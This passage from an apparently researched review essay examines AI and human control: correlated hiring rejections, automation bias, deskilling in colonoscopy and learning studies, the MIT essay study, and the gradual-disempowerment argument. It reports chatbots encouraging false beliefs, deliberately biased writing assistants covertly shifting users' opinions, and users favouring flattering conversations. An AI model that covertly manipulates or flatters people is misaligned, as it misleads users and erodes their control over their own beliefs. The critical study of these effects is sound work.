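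Some of those people may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs, which a good recruiter would have noticed too. But pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days, so someone who played badly one afternoon could be at a disadvantage with every employer that used it for most of a year. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with the experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which employers' replies looked independent. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the experiment used fictitious applicants with similar qualifications, which left employers less to agree about.

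Language models from different companies may make the same decisions. Bone and colleagues found that all ten models they tested rejected the same candidate in 17.3% of cases, up from 5.6% for the base versions. The rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age, mostly because of the bias against older people. But much of this agreement could come from the models choosing the better candidate, since every model compared the same two people for the same job. In a separate simulation, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much more exclusion when all employers used one model than when they used different ones.

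The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that people whom a shared system excludes everywhere could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would reduce the exclusion rather than shift it to someone else. That condition is hard to meet if the number of jobs stays the same. Using several models would spread rejections more evenly, which would help people like Behm, but wouldn't by itself make any single decision fairer.

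Checks on individual employers can't detect whether the same people are failing everywhere. American regulators usually look more closely when one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all pymetrics applications, Black applicants passed at 90% of the white rate, which meets that standard, though about a tenth of the positions examined fell short of it. To detect repeated failures by the same people, researchers needed records that followed each applicant from one employer to the next.

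## Does relying on AI reduce people's control over their own lives?

The claim that AI takes decisions away from people can mean several things. People may stop checking what a system tells them, or lose the skills to manage without it. The system may shape their opinions without their noticing, or they may hand over choices they would rather have made themselves. Any of these could be true without the others, and researchers have mostly studied them separately.

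### Do people stop checking?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem the system failed to flag (an error of omission). Accepting advice isn't a bias in itself. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as trusting a language model more than its capabilities justify.

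In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% across all six cases, compared with 85% for the rest.

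Neither experiment tested the doctors without AI, so the results show how much worse they did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first unaided and later with AI. Wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct first estimate at a rate of 7%, but they were more accurate overall with AI than without.

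Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. The evidence on time pressure is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance. Explanations of the answer can increase overreliance, unless they make the answer easy to verify.

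### The colonoscopy studies

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone used to have. The best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The clinics switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed on days without it.

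In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, but adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the difference. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.69 corresponds to a fall from 28.4% to about 21.5%.

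The clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A heavier workload is one possible explanation, since the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other criticisms, including that the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and the confidence interval only just includes zero. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, barely changed, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half.

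*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and found no significant loss of skill. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies at the start and 27.2% at the end. However, the confidence interval allows for a fall to about 23%, so the trial can't rule out an effect nearly as large as the one in the Polish study.

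Even if AI caused the Polish decline, the doctors may have paid less attention rather than lost their ability. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes an experiment that could help distinguish these explanations. Teams would receive an AI tool in random order, and researchers would later take it away for controlled tests.

### Learning with AI

Students and trainees face the different risk of never acquiring the skill. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues tested this on nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes.

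During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils with books but no AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with books, while pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same. The tutor therefore prevented the harm, but its users learned no more than the pupils with books, despite their much higher practice scores. The hints may not explain the whole difference between the two tools, because the researchers also gave the tutor the correct solutions, whereas the ordinary chatbot often made mistakes.

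*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments on American adults. A randomly chosen group could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, but lost access without warning for the last three. The table shows how people did on those three.

| Task | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
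|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, because the researchers excluded people who did badly on the early problems, and weak participants who had the AI could pass with its help. The second experiment fixed this with a test beforehand. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers, so some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the AI. The researchers tested them immediately, so it is unclear whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

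In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers, most with years of experience, learn an unfamiliar software library. Half could use an AI assistant. This group didn't finish significantly faster than the group without AI, and scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on a quiz afterwards. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper gives 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

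How people used the AI seemed to matter. The four programmers who just had it write the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, and the more curious ones may have asked better questions and learned more. The second fractions experiment shows that such comparisons can mislead. People who had access to the AI but reported not using it got 89% right, compared with 77% among people who never had it, even though an unused chatbot can hardly have taught them fractions.

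Some trials have found that AI helps people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised people's scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In an earlier trial by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved students' essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned. In a trial at Harvard by Kestin and colleagues (2025), physics students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from a well-taught class. The evidence suggests that people often end up worse at an exercise when AI does it for them, but that AI can help when it makes them think.

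Employers and teachers may not notice when someone using AI isn't building skills. Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even if only one of them is becoming more skilled. Learners may not notice either. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial of almost 1,000 consultants in which those using AI did better at data science tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about their new skills than those without it. They were also more confident in what AI could do.

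### The MIT essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most famous study in this area and one of the weakest. Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while sensors on their heads recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users showed the lowest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

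People who have a machine write for them can be expected to show less of the brain activity involved in writing and to remember less of the text, though news reports took these results as evidence that ChatGPT damages the brain. The claim of a lasting effect depends on the study's fourth session, to which only 18 people returned. Nine of them had been using ChatGPT and now wrote without it, and their brain connectivity was weaker than that of people who had written unaided from the start. Practice could explain the difference, because the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the others had already done so in earlier sessions.

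Stankovic and colleagues (2026) also question the study's analysis of the brain recordings and point out inconsistencies in the reported results. The study is reasonable evidence that people engage less with an essay they didn't write, but not that using ChatGPT makes them worse at thinking.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Like chatbots that argue a position, writing assistants can change people's opinions through the text they suggest. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a GPT-3-based assistant that the researchers had set to suggest text favouring one side. People who used it were more likely to argue for that side, and their views in a survey afterwards also moved towards it.

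Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) also found that biased AI writing suggestions shifted people's attitudes, in two experiments with 2,582 people on subjects such as the death penalty (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). Most participants didn't notice the bias or think it had influenced them. Reading similar arguments as ordinary text had less effect, and warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent it from influencing them. One possible explanation is that people who accept a suggestion come to see the argument as their own.

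This is the clearest experimental evidence that AI can shape people's opinions without their knowledge. However, the researchers deliberately biased the assistants and measured opinions straight after the task, so the experiments don't show that commercial assistants have this effect or that it lasts. The chatbot that secretly argued with American voters for eight weeks had almost no effect, but a writing assistant has more opportunities to shape opinions because it can influence every sentence a person writes.

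### Handing over choices

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of control in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

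A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three patterns:

- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot encourages false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against the user.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, such as whether they are a good person.
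- **Action distortion:** the user has the chatbot make personal decisions or write messages that they then send unchanged.

One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Reality distortion was the most common severe pattern, appearing in 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300). The other two severe patterns were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate or severe patterns of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

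The researchers also found signs that some harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had done something on Claude's advice that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures exclude anyone who regretted a decision later or never told Claude about it.

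The ratings are only approximate. More than 95% of them fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A system that rated every conversation "mild" would do so for all but the severe ones. The study also doesn't compare these outcomes with what would have happened without Claude. Some of the people who had Claude write a break-up message would otherwise have asked a friend to write it, or sent something worse.

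In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, much as people prefer chatbots that flatter them. Approval was also above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values. People evidently dislike losing control once they notice it, but they have trouble noticing when their own beliefs are false.

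Among conversations that users rated, those with these patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had started confiding in it more, or different people were leaving ratings.

People often take a chatbot's advice. In a British trial with 2,302 participants by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), 75% of those who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks later, the people who had discussed a problem were no happier than those who had talked to GPT-4o about something else.

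### When delegation is a free choice

Delegating a task can give people more control over their lives. A man with dyslexia who uses a chatbot to write to his landlord may be able to dispute a bill for the first time. People also give up skills willingly. Sharma and colleagues cite navigating by the stars, which hardly anyone needs now that satellite navigation exists. They don't count deference or lost skills as disempowering in themselves.

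Whether a lost skill matters depends partly on how often the tool is missing, which is something researchers can measure. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that this is correct, and that regular use of AI lowers detection by 6.0 points whenever it is off. If *x* is the share of colonoscopies done with AI, the gain and the loss are equal when:

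8.1 × *x* = 6.0 × (1 − *x*), so *x* = 43%

Above that share, the clinic would find adenomas in more patients than if it had never bought the AI. But the 8.1 points could be too high if doctors in those trials had become worse at working without AI.

A tool that is always available can still be wrong, and its users need enough skill to notice. The result for programmers is more worrying than the loss of celestial navigation because the skill that suffered most was finding errors, which programmers need in order to check the AI's code. Similarly, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of a situation and work out what has gone wrong.

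Researchers could also test whether people delegate more to AI than they want to, much as the experiment on phone use let people set limits on their own apps. They could offer regular chatbot users a version that makes them attempt a problem before it answers. If many chose to keep it, that would suggest they had been delegating more than they wanted to.

Other disagreements are about values. Suppose a woman has a chatbot write all her messages to her boyfriend, both of them are happy with the result, and she never regrets it. Some people would say she has lost something important, and others would say she has found useful help. *Brainrot* lists the meaning people find in mastering a skill among the things overreliance puts at risk. Someone who values that meaning has a reason to keep a skill even if no experiment could show it to be useful.

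### Gradual disempowerment

The largest version of the claim concerns whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
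2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more of this work, competition pushes companies and governments to use it. Those that refuse fall behind.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to object, for example by going on strike.
4. The changes reinforce each other. Companies that rely on AI grow richer and can lobby for laws that suit them, which makes the process harder to reverse.

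Each step is open to dispute. People could keep the vote, own shares in the companies that use AI, and use their own AI to defend their interests. Supporters of the argument reply that rights are less secure when the people who hold them have no economic or military importance.

This argument is about the future, and there is little direct evidence for or against it. Liu and colleagues present their experiments as evidence for the hypothesis, but experiments in which people spend fifteen minutes on fractions can't show whether institutions will stop responding to people. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that the scenario could happen with or without the individual patterns they measured. People could all remain skilled and clear-headed and still lose their influence if nobody needed their work.

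Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, because a government funded mainly by oil depends less on taxing its citizens. Many such governments are authoritarian, but political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.
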